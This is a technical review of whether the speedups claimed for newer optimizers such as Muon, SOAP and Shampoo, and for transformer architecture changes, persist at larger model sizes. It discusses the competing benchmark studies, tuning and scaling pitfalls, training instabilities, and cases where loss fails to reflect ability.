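Optimizers are the best-documented case of a compute multiplier that seems to shrink as models grow. AdamW has been the standard for nearly a decade, and about ten newer optimizers came with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times. Since 2025, several groups have retested such optimizers at several model sizes, and they disagree about how much of the speedup remains at the largest size. The dispute is mainly about Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW treats each weight separately.

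### What the optimizers do to a gradient

The gradient of a weight matrix has one number for each weight, so it is a matrix of the same shape. For example, a two-by-two weight matrix might have a gradient G with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying G by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). G therefore scales vectors along (1, 1) by 9 and vectors along (1, −1) by 1. These two factors are its singular values.

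AdamW divides each entry of G by that entry's recent size, which turns every entry into 1 on the first step. The resulting matrix sends (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (1, −1) to (0, 0), so the update has no component in the weaker direction.

Muon orthogonalizes the matrix, keeping the directions and setting every strength to 1. For G, the result is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer learns equally fast in both directions. In practice, Muon orthogonalizes a running average of gradients, and AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization layers.

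Finding the directions exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result. It divides the matrix by its overall size (9.06 for G) and then repeats the step

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round leaves the directions alone and changes a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. For G, five rounds give:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
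| Strength along (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Strength along (1, −1) | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

The strengths never settle at exactly 1, but after two rounds they are nearly equal. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) found that ten rounds were more accurate than five but did not produce better models.

Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, called L and R, and uses L^(-1/4)·G·R^(-1/4) as the update. On the first step there are no earlier gradients to average, so L and R both have strengths of 81 and 1. Their −1/4 powers have strengths of 1/3 and 1, so the 9 becomes 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1 and the result is again the identity. SOAP uses L and R only to choose coordinates. It rotates G so that (1, 1) and (1, −1) become the axes, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back, which also gives the identity. Later in training the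 three methods differ because L and R contain information about past gradients that Muon does not store.

### A speedup that falls from 1.4 to 1.1

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026; first version September 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1 to 8 times the compute-optimal amount of data, which they took to be 20 tokens per parameter.

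The researchers spent most of their effort on tuning. At six combinations of model size and data, they swept each optimizer's settings one at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the sweeps until no change met that threshold. At six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had varied among the first six. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the settings with a fitted formula. When they ran a full sweep for AdamW at that size, no settings lowered the loss by more than 0.003 compared with the predicted ones.

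Speedup is the number of training tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss, divided by the number that optimizer used. The first number is estimated from a curve fitted to AdamW's final loss at different token counts, with a separate curve for each model size. Both models are the same size, so the speedup is also the ratio of their training compute, ignoring the optimizers' own calculations.

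No optimizer achieved a speedup over AdamW of more than 1.4 times. Muon, SOAP and a related method called Kron came close to 1.4 on the smallest models, but fell to about 1.3 on the next two sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, no better than NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. On ten standard tests, the Muon model averaged 67.0 and the AdamW model 67.2. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

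At a fixed model size, by contrast, the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers grew with the number of tokens per parameter. A very small proxy model trained for a long time would therefore show the largest speedup. The ranking also changed with more data, as SOAP and Kron overtook Muon at 8 times the compute-optimal amount. Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, stayed within about 5 percent of AdamW but fell further behind as models grew.

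Wen and colleagues trace many of the larger published claims to weak baselines. Several papers had copied a learning rate of 0.0006 from GPT-3's recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters. Retuning it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for many new optimizers. Smaller oversights matter too. In one AdamW sweep, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263, which is equivalent to training with about 1.2 times the compute, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05. Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make a comparison fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion.

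Comparing optimizers partway through training causes a different error, because their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. Changing only the weight decay can also make the loss fall faster at first and level off sooner. An automated search that stops unpromising runs early relies on these partway comparisons.

### Rankings that depend on batch size

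Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar test in the same month and got a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models with 124 million to 720 million parameters. At 720 million, the best two optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces gradient noise. Both beat Muon and SOAP by a clear margin.

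At 124 million parameters, with batches of 131,000 tokens, Muon and SOAP had been among the best optimizers, along with AdEMAMix. Qiu and colleagues read the results as evidence that the speedups of matrix-based optimizers shrink with scale, but batch size changed along with model size. The smallest models trained with batches of 16,000, 131,000 or 262,000 tokens, the 583-million-parameter model with 2 million, and the largest with 1 million. MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew, so its rise in the rankings may be due more to batch size than to model size.

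Semenov and colleagues also found that AdamW caught up with Muon and SOAP in longer runs, whereas Wen and colleagues found that more data helped the matrix-based optimizers. Tuning probably explains part of this difference. Semenov and colleagues tuned the small models on 2.1 billion tokens and kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned at 16.8 billion tokens, Muon and SOAP moved closer to AdEMAMix.

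Wen and colleagues attribute the different rankings mainly to batch size. Their own batches held at least 400,000 tokens, and they argue that noise-reduction methods help most when batches are small and gradients are noisy. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because AdEMAMix and MARS also led with batches of 1 million tokens. For those results, Wen and colleagues point to learning rates. The best learning rates they found at 520 million parameters were between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million, partly carried over from smaller models.

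### Whether better scaling rules restore the gain

Qiu and colleagues argued in December 2025 that the shrinking speedup comes from poorly scaled settings. Their multipliers for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo held near 1.4 at every size. They used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by their count, and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly only on the smallest model. For the larger models, they scaled the learning rates by µP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Halving or doubling the larger models' learning rate or weight decay did not improve results for any of the three optimizers or AdamW.

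Muon needs a different weight decay rule from AdamW because its learning rate scales differently with width. µP lowers AdamW's learning rate in wider models, which also reduces the shrinkage of the weights by about the right amount. Muon's learning rate stays constant for square matrices, so the shrinkage also stays constant unless the developer lowers the weight decay. Without that change, the shrinkage is three times too strong at three times the width. Using AdamW's learning rate rule for Muon is also a mistake. When Qiu and colleagues scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

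That number is close to what Wen and colleagues measured, and their procedure could have allowed such an error. For Muon, they rescaled only the learning rate. They treated weight decay as stable because one value had stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss at all six combinations in their initial sweeps. A gap of 0.0064 corresponds to only about 4 percent of compute, but those sweeps stopped at 520 million parameters. The full sweep they describe at 1.2 billion was for AdamW. The steepest part of the decline, from 1.3 to 1.1, came at a size where they had checked AdamW's settings more thoroughly than Muon's.

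*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this explanation. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was still only about 10 percent faster than AdamW, but with Hyperball it was 20 to 30 percent faster, and the gap grew with longer training. Hyperball also helps Adam. On a public speed benchmark, it cut Adam's steps from 5,625 to 4,875, while Muon needed 3,325 with or without it. Some of the recovered gain may therefore come from Hyperball itself, and comparing Muon with Hyperball to AdamW without it does not separate that part from Muon's contribution.

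Poor scaling of settings probably explains much of the fall in speedup from 1.3 to 1.1, but not all of it, because Wen and colleagues tuned Muon directly at the three smaller sizes and still saw a slight decline. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only 120,000 tokens and expected larger ones to favor the matrix-based optimizers. If they are right, Wen and colleagues should have seen a bigger speedup with their larger batches, but they saw a smaller one. No one in this dispute has run the experiment most likely to settle it, which is to sweep both learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers at several batch sizes and at 1 billion parameters or more.

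### Muon in large training runs

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, reported the largest gain. They trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute, a multiplier of 1.9. They chose AdamW's settings by grid search and reused them for Muon, after rescaling Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's. Sharing settings should, if anything, handicap Muon, so it cannot explain why their multiplier is the highest.

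Their fitted curves also suggest that Muon's multiplier falls as compute grows. The loss is 2.506·C^(-0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(-0.054) for AdamW, so Muon's loss falls slightly more slowly. If C is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs each), the unit that gives sensible losses, the multiplier is 2.2 for the smallest model and 2.0 for the largest. At 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about what Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2, it would be 1.4. But that extrapolates by a factor of more than 8,000, and rounding in the published exponents alone could put the multiplier anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7.

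Two problems appeared only when Moonshot scaled Muon up. One was that Muon's lead faded on larger models trained on more tokens, because the original version had no weight decay and the weights kept growing. Liu and colleagues added weight decay and tested it on an 800-million-parameter model trained on five times the compute-optimal amount of data. This version did better than both plain Muon and AdamW.

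The other problem was the growth of attention scores. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the highest scores passed 1,000 when Moonshot used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active for each token. Scores that high often lead to sudden jumps in the loss or to divergence. Moonshot saw such growth less often with AdamW. Its remedy, QK-Clip, checks each attention head after every update. If the highest score is 400 and the limit is 100, QK-Clip halves both of the weight matrices that produce the score, which brings it back to 100. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active), on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model whose attention scores grew in the same way and whose developers used the same remedy. The PyTorch project, which maintains a machine-learning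 library, also lists GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, as trained with Muon.

These runs show that Muon works at very large scale, but they don't show how much compute it saves, because no one trained a matching model with AdamW. Moonshot did train an AdamW version of Moonlight, a model with 16 billion total parameters. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher on ten of eleven tests, including 37.2 against 29.3 on the coding test HumanEval. Both learning rates were still high at that point, so this is the kind of mid-training comparison that Wen and colleagues warn about.

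The best evidence above 10 billion parameters comes from Nvidia. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens, once with AdamW and once with Muon, both with a batch size of 25 million tokens. Muon reached a lower loss. The model trained with Muon scored 58.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 54.5 for AdamW, and averaged 82.5 on two mathematics tests, compared with 79.7. The coding average was 62.2 with both optimizers. When a model with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) was trained on 1 trillion tokens, Muon again reached a lower loss and scored 4.5 points higher than AdamW in coding, but 3.3 points lower in mathematics.

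Khona and colleagues matched the update sizes of the two optimizers and gave both a weight decay of 0.1, rather than tuning each separately. On the larger model, Muon also had twice AdamW's batch size, and only the Muon run increased its batch size gradually. The results are evidence against Muon's gain disappearing at scale, but they do not provide a compute multiplier. Much of the benefit may come from Muon's ability to keep working well at large batch sizes where AdamW deteriorated. A developer who wants to spread training over more processors would value that ability even if the multiplier at small batch sizes were close to 1.

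Results with SOAP show that a small proxy can understate an optimizer's instability at larger sizes. To save time, SOAP's standard code updates its coordinates only every ten steps, and leaves the current gradient out of each update. With large batches, this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model oscillate, but the model recovered, while an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the coordinates at every step with the current gradient. With a further change to how it averages past gradients, SOAP slightly outperformed Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model.

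The evidence so far goes against the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though no one has tested it cleanly. Wen, Dang and colleagues compared the two at 8 billion parameters, training on 159 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Muon's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers used Muon with Hyperball and picked both sets of settings by hand.

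Gains in loss may also fail to carry over to fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measured how much models learned from fine-tuning and how much they forgot. With little pretraining data, models pretrained with Muon had the better trade-off. With more data, AdamW overtook Muon, and this reversal took less data in larger models.

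### Tokens saved and time saved

All the multipliers above leave out the time the optimizer takes. For an n-by-n matrix, each round of Muon's approximation needs three matrix multiplications of 2n³ operations, so five rounds take 30n³. The rest of the training step takes about 6n² operations per token, or 6n²B for a batch of B tokens. The overhead is therefore about 5n/B, which is 16 percent at a width of 512 and a batch of 16,384 tokens, and half a percent at a width of 4,096 and a batch of 4 million.

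Measured overheads vary more than this, because small matrices use a processor inefficiently and large models must exchange data between processors. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW did better on the language models when compared by running time, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of each run. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested generative models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss at all four sizes, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. *DMuon* (2026) describes an implementation that splits the work among processors and brings the average step to within 2 percent of AdamW's time.

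An automated search that gives each candidate a few minutes on one processor could therefore reject Muon because of overhead that nearly disappears in a large run. Light tuning may also hurt Muon more than AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* found that one randomly chosen configuration gave results that were on average 13.7 percent worse than the optimizer's best for Muon and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW.

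### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps avoid the errors that these studies identified.

1. On the smallest rung of the ladder, sweep every setting of both optimizers, including weight decay, batch size and warmup, until no single change lowers the loss by more than the variation between identical runs.
2. Repeat the sweeps on at least two larger rungs to learn which settings move, and fit a separate scaling rule for each optimizer.
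3. Run every model to the end of its own learning-rate schedule and compare only final losses. Use at least two ratios of tokens to parameters, such as 20 and 160.
4. Include the batch size planned for the target scale.
5. On the largest rung, halve and double both the learning rate and the weight decay. With the unchanged settings, this takes five runs per optimizer. If any of them beats the prediction, retune before drawing conclusions.
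6. Convert the losses into compute multipliers with a curve fitted to the retuned AdamW runs, and report the time saved separately.
7. Log the highest attention scores, the size of the weights and any loss spikes on every rung. Steady growth from rung to rung is a warning even if the loss looks normal.

If the new optimizer comes with an extra technique, such as Hyperball, AdamW should get it too. The published results vary widely in how well they meet these standards, as the last column of the table shows.

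| Optimizer | Parameters | Gain over AdamW | Source | AdamW baseline retuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, SOAP | 130 million | Up to 1.4× | Wen and colleagues | Yes |
| Muon, SOAP | 300–520 million | About 1.3× | Wen and colleagues | Yes |
| Muon, SOAP | 1.2 billion | About 1.1× | Wen and colleagues | Predicted settings, checked with one full sweep |
| Lion | 130–520 million | Roughly none, worsening with size | Wen and colleagues | Yes |
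| AdEMAMix, MARS | 720 million | Lowest final losses | Semenov and colleagues | Yes, at one training length |
| Muon, SOAP, Shampoo | 190 million–1.4 billion | About 1.4× at every size | Qiu and colleagues | At the smallest size, then scaled by rule and checked |
| Muon | 399 million–1.5 billion | About 1.9× | Liu and colleagues | Yes |
| Muon with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2–1.3× | Wen, Dang and colleagues | Yes, but without Hyperball |
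| Muon with Hyperball | 8 billion | Loss 0.04 lower | Wen, Dang and colleagues | No, settings picked by hand |
| Muon | 16 billion (3 billion active) | Better on 10 of 11 tests, mid-training | Liu and colleagues | No, shared settings |
| Muon | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Lower loss | Khona and colleagues | No, shared settings |
| Muon | 72 billion (8 billion active) | Lower loss at twice the batch size | Khona and colleagues | No, shared settings |

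## Testing architecture changes at several model sizes

Unlike an optimizer change, an architecture change alters the design of the finished network. It usually also changes the number of parameters, the operations per token or the time per training step. Researchers can seldom hold all of these equal, so two careful tests of the same change can give different compute multipliers. Some changes also weaken an ability that barely affects the validation loss.

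### Two early studies

By 2021, researchers had published dozens of changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. To find out why, Fedus, Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 changes in one Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline had 223 million parameters and trained on 34 billion tokens. Nearly every variant had about as many parameters or operations as the baseline, and almost all used the same hyperparameters.

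Most of the changes did not help, but some did, including a few small ones. SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate to the feed-forward layers (the part of each block that processes tokens one at a time), lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler normalization layer, lowered it to 1.821 and made training 5 percent faster. A more elaborate output layer, the mixture of softmaxes, also reached 1.821 but completed 36 percent fewer steps per second. Several of the other successful changes had been developed in the same codebase, which led Fedus and colleagues to suspect that many published gains depend on implementation details. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

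Using the same hyperparameters throughout could have handicapped changes that need different settings, so the researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps. This is weak evidence that tuning would not have changed the results, because it covers one architecture, and Lourie and colleagues later needed hundreds of trials to tune small models reliably.

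As with optimizers, stopping runs early can mislead a search. An eighth of the way through training, the mixture of softmaxes had a higher loss than the baseline (2.227 against 2.182), but it finished with a lower one. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between layers, was level with the baseline at that point but finished with a higher loss, 1.874. It scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with the baseline's 71.7.

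All of these models were about the same size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at up to five sizes each, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The standard transformer improved most steeply with compute, though it did not have the lowest loss at every size. Lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a weighted average over nearby tokens, clearly falls behind at larger sizes. GLUE in the table is another set of language-understanding tests.

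| Parameters of the standard transformer | Loss: standard | Loss: convolution | GLUE: standard | GLUE: convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.50 | 69.3 | 51.1 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 2.10 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| 223 million | 1.75 | 1.95 | 83.8 | 73.8 |
| 738 million | 1.61 | 1.76 | 86.4 | 76.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.75 | 87.8 | 73.3 |

The two designs had nearly the same loss at the smallest size, so a search that compared only loss at that size would have had little basis for rejecting the convolution. But their GLUE scores already differed by 18 points at that size.

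Some of the differences in slope probably come from how Tay and colleagues matched the models. The transformer with gated feed-forward layers beat the standard transformer by 0.12 at the smallest size and tied with it at the largest. But the smallest gated model had 26 million parameters and its baseline had 16 million, whereas the two largest models were almost equal in size. The extra parameters inflate the lead at the smallest size, so the gain appears to fade faster with scale than it does.

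### The same test five years later

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared 19 changes with a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters, training each model on 23 billion tokens. Their main score was the average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

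Six changes scored at least two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored at least two below it, and seven fell in between. Testing 19 changes makes a few lucky results likely, so Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold. Only two improvements passed it. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which normalizes the input of each attention layer but the output of each feed-forward layer, gained 0.7 points.

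They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three diverged, including HybridNorm. The seven changes that had looked promising and finished training all beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination that had ranked seventh came first. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, but seven changes are too few to distinguish this from zero.

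The agreement in sign across all seven comparisons is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because every comparison used the same baseline run. If that run was unlucky, every change would have looked better. The 3-billion-parameter models also trained on the same 23 billion tokens as the smaller models, which lowered the ratio of tokens to parameters from about 19 to 8.

Like Fedus and colleagues, the Tencent group deliberately kept the recipe fixed, arguing that tuning each change separately would make the comparison less controlled. A fixed recipe is a good test of whether a developer can drop a change into existing code, but it favors the baseline because developers have already tuned such recipes for the standard design.

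### How much of past progress depended on scale

The changes that have mattered most may be ones whose benefit grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues examined this in two steps. First, they replaced individual components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tested at least three learning rates for each variant.

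| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, which has no gate | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

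The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Based on the separate measurements, reverting the position encoding, normalization, activation and schedule together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the fitted scaling laws showed a factor of only 1.33. Estimates from individual training curves give 2.7, so much of the shortfall comes from the method of measurement. Even so, multiplying the separate gains of the changes a search selects will probably overestimate their combined gain.

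The second step was a scaling comparison between transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before them. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture at 11 widths. With a loss floor of 1.9, the reducible losses were:

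- LSTM: 39.7·C^(-0.067)
- Transformer with components from about 2017: 74.9·C^(-0.089)
- Modern transformer: 86.2·C^(-0.093)

With the first and last of these, the formula gives a compute multiplier of about 6 at 10^15 FLOPs, 15 at 10^16 and 37 at 10^17, which is close to the compute used in the largest runs. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a large budget for 2023, the multiplier would be in the thousands.

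At that budget, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at a factor of 3,360. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352. Balancing parameters and data better contributes another factor of 3.7, because developers had been following a rule that made models too large for their number of training tokens. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from refinements that they treat as equally useful at every scale. The first two factors make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

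This total extrapolates by a factor of more than 50,000 beyond the largest run and is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, and the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study gave 6,930. In all of these variations, most of the gain came from the two scale-dependent changes, so that conclusion is firmer than the total.

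The experiments probably understate the advantage of attention over a fixed-size memory, because the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

The distinction between scale-dependent changes and ordinary refinements is also less sharp than it appears. Gundlach and colleagues treat the exponents of the older and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, as practically equal. If those values are exact, the combined multiplier of the refinements would grow by a factor of 1.7 between 10^17 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs.

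A scale-dependent gain can look modest on a small model, or even like a loss. If the fitted curves hold below the measured range, the LSTM and the modern transformer tie at around 10^13 FLOPs. Below that, a search that started from an LSTM would reject the transformer, the most valuable change of the period.

A later experiment with more compute also found modest gains from refinements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published recipes of successive years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest recipe had a compute multiplier of 3.7 over the oldest, measured on ten fairly easy tests, while newer training data gave a multiplier of 12. Patel and Han caution that runs of this size miss gains that depend on scale or long contexts. They also argue that architecture research mainly helped by making large runs possible,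 because it prevented training from diverging or running out of memory. A compute multiplier measured at small scale does not include that benefit.

Public data on large models cannot show how much progress depends on scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rated 179 models on a single measure of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold per year. The estimate depends on how much ability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same. They could measure this in only three families of models, and the annual factor ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the family. They assumed that progress was equally fast at all scales because they had too little data to test this in detail. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as possible but unproven that a handful of scale-dependent changes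 account for much of the measured gain.

### Instability that appears only in larger models

Hyper-connections show how a change can lower the loss and still make a large run unsafe. They replace the transformer's single running sum of layer outputs with several, typically four, and learn how to mix them. If the rows of X are the parallel sums, one layer computes

X_next = B·X + C·F(A·X)

where F is the ordinary attention or feed-forward layer. A combines the sums into one input for F, C distributes the output of F among them, and B mixes the sums with one another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, report that the full method lowered the loss by 0.027 in preliminary tests at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. B alone accounted for 0.022.

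B also causes the danger, because a signal from an early layer passes through the B of every later one. Suppose there are two sums and B has the rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). It turns the values (1, 1) into (1.1, 1.1), which is 10 percent growth. If this happens at every layer, the signal reaches 3.1 times its original size after 12 layers, which a model can tolerate, but 3,000 times after 84 layers.

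Xie and colleagues observed growth of that size in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the amplification across layers peaked at about 3,000, compared with a healthy value near 1. In a shallow proxy, this growth has few layers to build up over, and a short run might end before the loss jumps.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires B to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. In the example, B might become a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). It still mixes the sums, turning (2, 0) into (1.4, 0.6), but their average stays at 1. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the average stays the same however many layers the model has. mHC produces these matrices by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns until each one adds up to 1.

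A comparison by FLOPs would also have left out much of the extra training time, because mixing four sums takes little arithmetic but requires the processor to move more data. Xie and colleagues count about 11 times as many values read and written per layer for hyper-connections with four sums as for the single sum, excluding the traffic inside F. With specially written code, mHC added 6.7 percent to training time. DeepSeek has since used mHC in the models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. As with Muon in Kimi K2, this shows that the method works in large models but not how much compute it saves.

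Zhao and colleagues also tested a reduced version of hyper-connections, because their shared code could not support the learned mixing of each layer's inputs. This version lowered the average test score by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training diverged at 3 billion, after 18,300 steps. The reduced implementation may have contributed to these poor results.

HybridNorm is a more worrying case because it had passed the strict threshold at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, Zhao and colleagues trained it with three random seeds, and all three runs diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Engineers often watch gradient size for signs of trouble, but here it matched the healthy baseline until just before the failure. A run with SSMax, which changes how attention scores become weights, also failed, but with clear warning. Its gradient size rose from 27 to 1,578 over about 1,600 steps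 before the failure.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the HybridNorm failures to the larger model's four extra layers, since normalizing after a layer is known to let signals grow with depth. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it stayed the same while the width rose from 2,048 to 3,072. Under µP, it would have fallen by a third for the hidden matrices. The runs therefore show that HybridNorm fails when the recipe is unchanged, but not whether it would also fail with a properly scaled recipe.

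### Deficits that the loss does not show

Changes to attention can lower test scores a lot even when the loss rises only slightly. Attention normally uses a softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to 1. Sigmoid attention sets each weight independently. In the Tencent tests at 1.2 billion parameters, its validation loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but the baseline's average test score was 48.3 percent and sigmoid attention's was 32.2 percent, which is close to guessing on tests that are mostly multiple-choice. SSMax, another change to attention, raised the loss by 3.0 percent and lowered the average score by 6 points. A change to the connections between layers also lowered the score by 6 points, but it raised the loss by 13 percent.

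With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2.4 percent difference in loss corresponds to about 1.6 times the compute, so a search that scored sigmoid attention by loss would have rejected it anyway. The greater risk is a change that damages an ability but leaves the loss unchanged or saves enough time to look like an improvement.

A model can have a lower loss than another and still do much worse on a task. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, Performer, which approximates attention so that the compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, had a loss of 2.16 with 739 million parameters. The standard transformer with 16 million parameters had a higher loss, 2.47, but scored 73.6 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, where Performer scored 30.8. When MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the part of the model that reads the input, grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion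 parameters, its loss fell from 2.15 to 1.61, but its GLUE score also fell, from 65.4 to 57.3.

By contrast, Lourie and colleagues found that models with normalization before each layer and models with normalization after it scored about the same on simple tests when their losses were equal. The results probably differ because moving a normalization layer leaves every token able to look up any other, while convolution and approximate attention restrict this. Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from their neighbors, so a model that is poor at looking things up can still have a good average loss.

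Short training sequences make such deficits even harder to detect. Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, Fedus and colleagues 512, Zhao and colleagues 1,024, and Patel and Han 2,048. None of these experiments could show whether a design fails to use information from 50,000 tokens earlier.

### Changes that held at larger sizes

Mixture-of-experts models are among the architecture changes with the best evidence. They replace each feed-forward layer with many alternatives, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much computation. In tests by Fedus and colleagues, a 1.1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model called Switch Transformer reached a loss of 1.758, compared with 1.838 for a 223-million-parameter baseline. It used only 5 percent more operations than the baseline, though each step took about 10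 percent longer.

Interpolating between the standard transformers tested by Tay and colleagues gives rough compute multipliers for Switch of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8 at 174 million, 460 million and 2 billion parameters. The trend broke at 30 billion, where the model had a higher loss than one with 4 billion. Tay and colleagues blame their choice of dimensions for that model and advise readers not to judge the design by it. Without that explanation, the gain would seem to disappear at scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from several other published comparisons that the multiplier is at most about 2 when the number of experts stays fixed. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, shows that developers can train such models at very large scale.

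Gated feed-forward layers also helped at 3.6 million parameters in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and at 223 million in experiments by Fedus and colleagues, and they are now standard in Llama-style models. The evidence is mixed on whether the gain stays as large in bigger models. At 2.9 billion parameters, Tay and colleagues found no difference in loss between the gated and standard models, but the gated model scored higher on SuperGLUE (82.9 versus 81.5).

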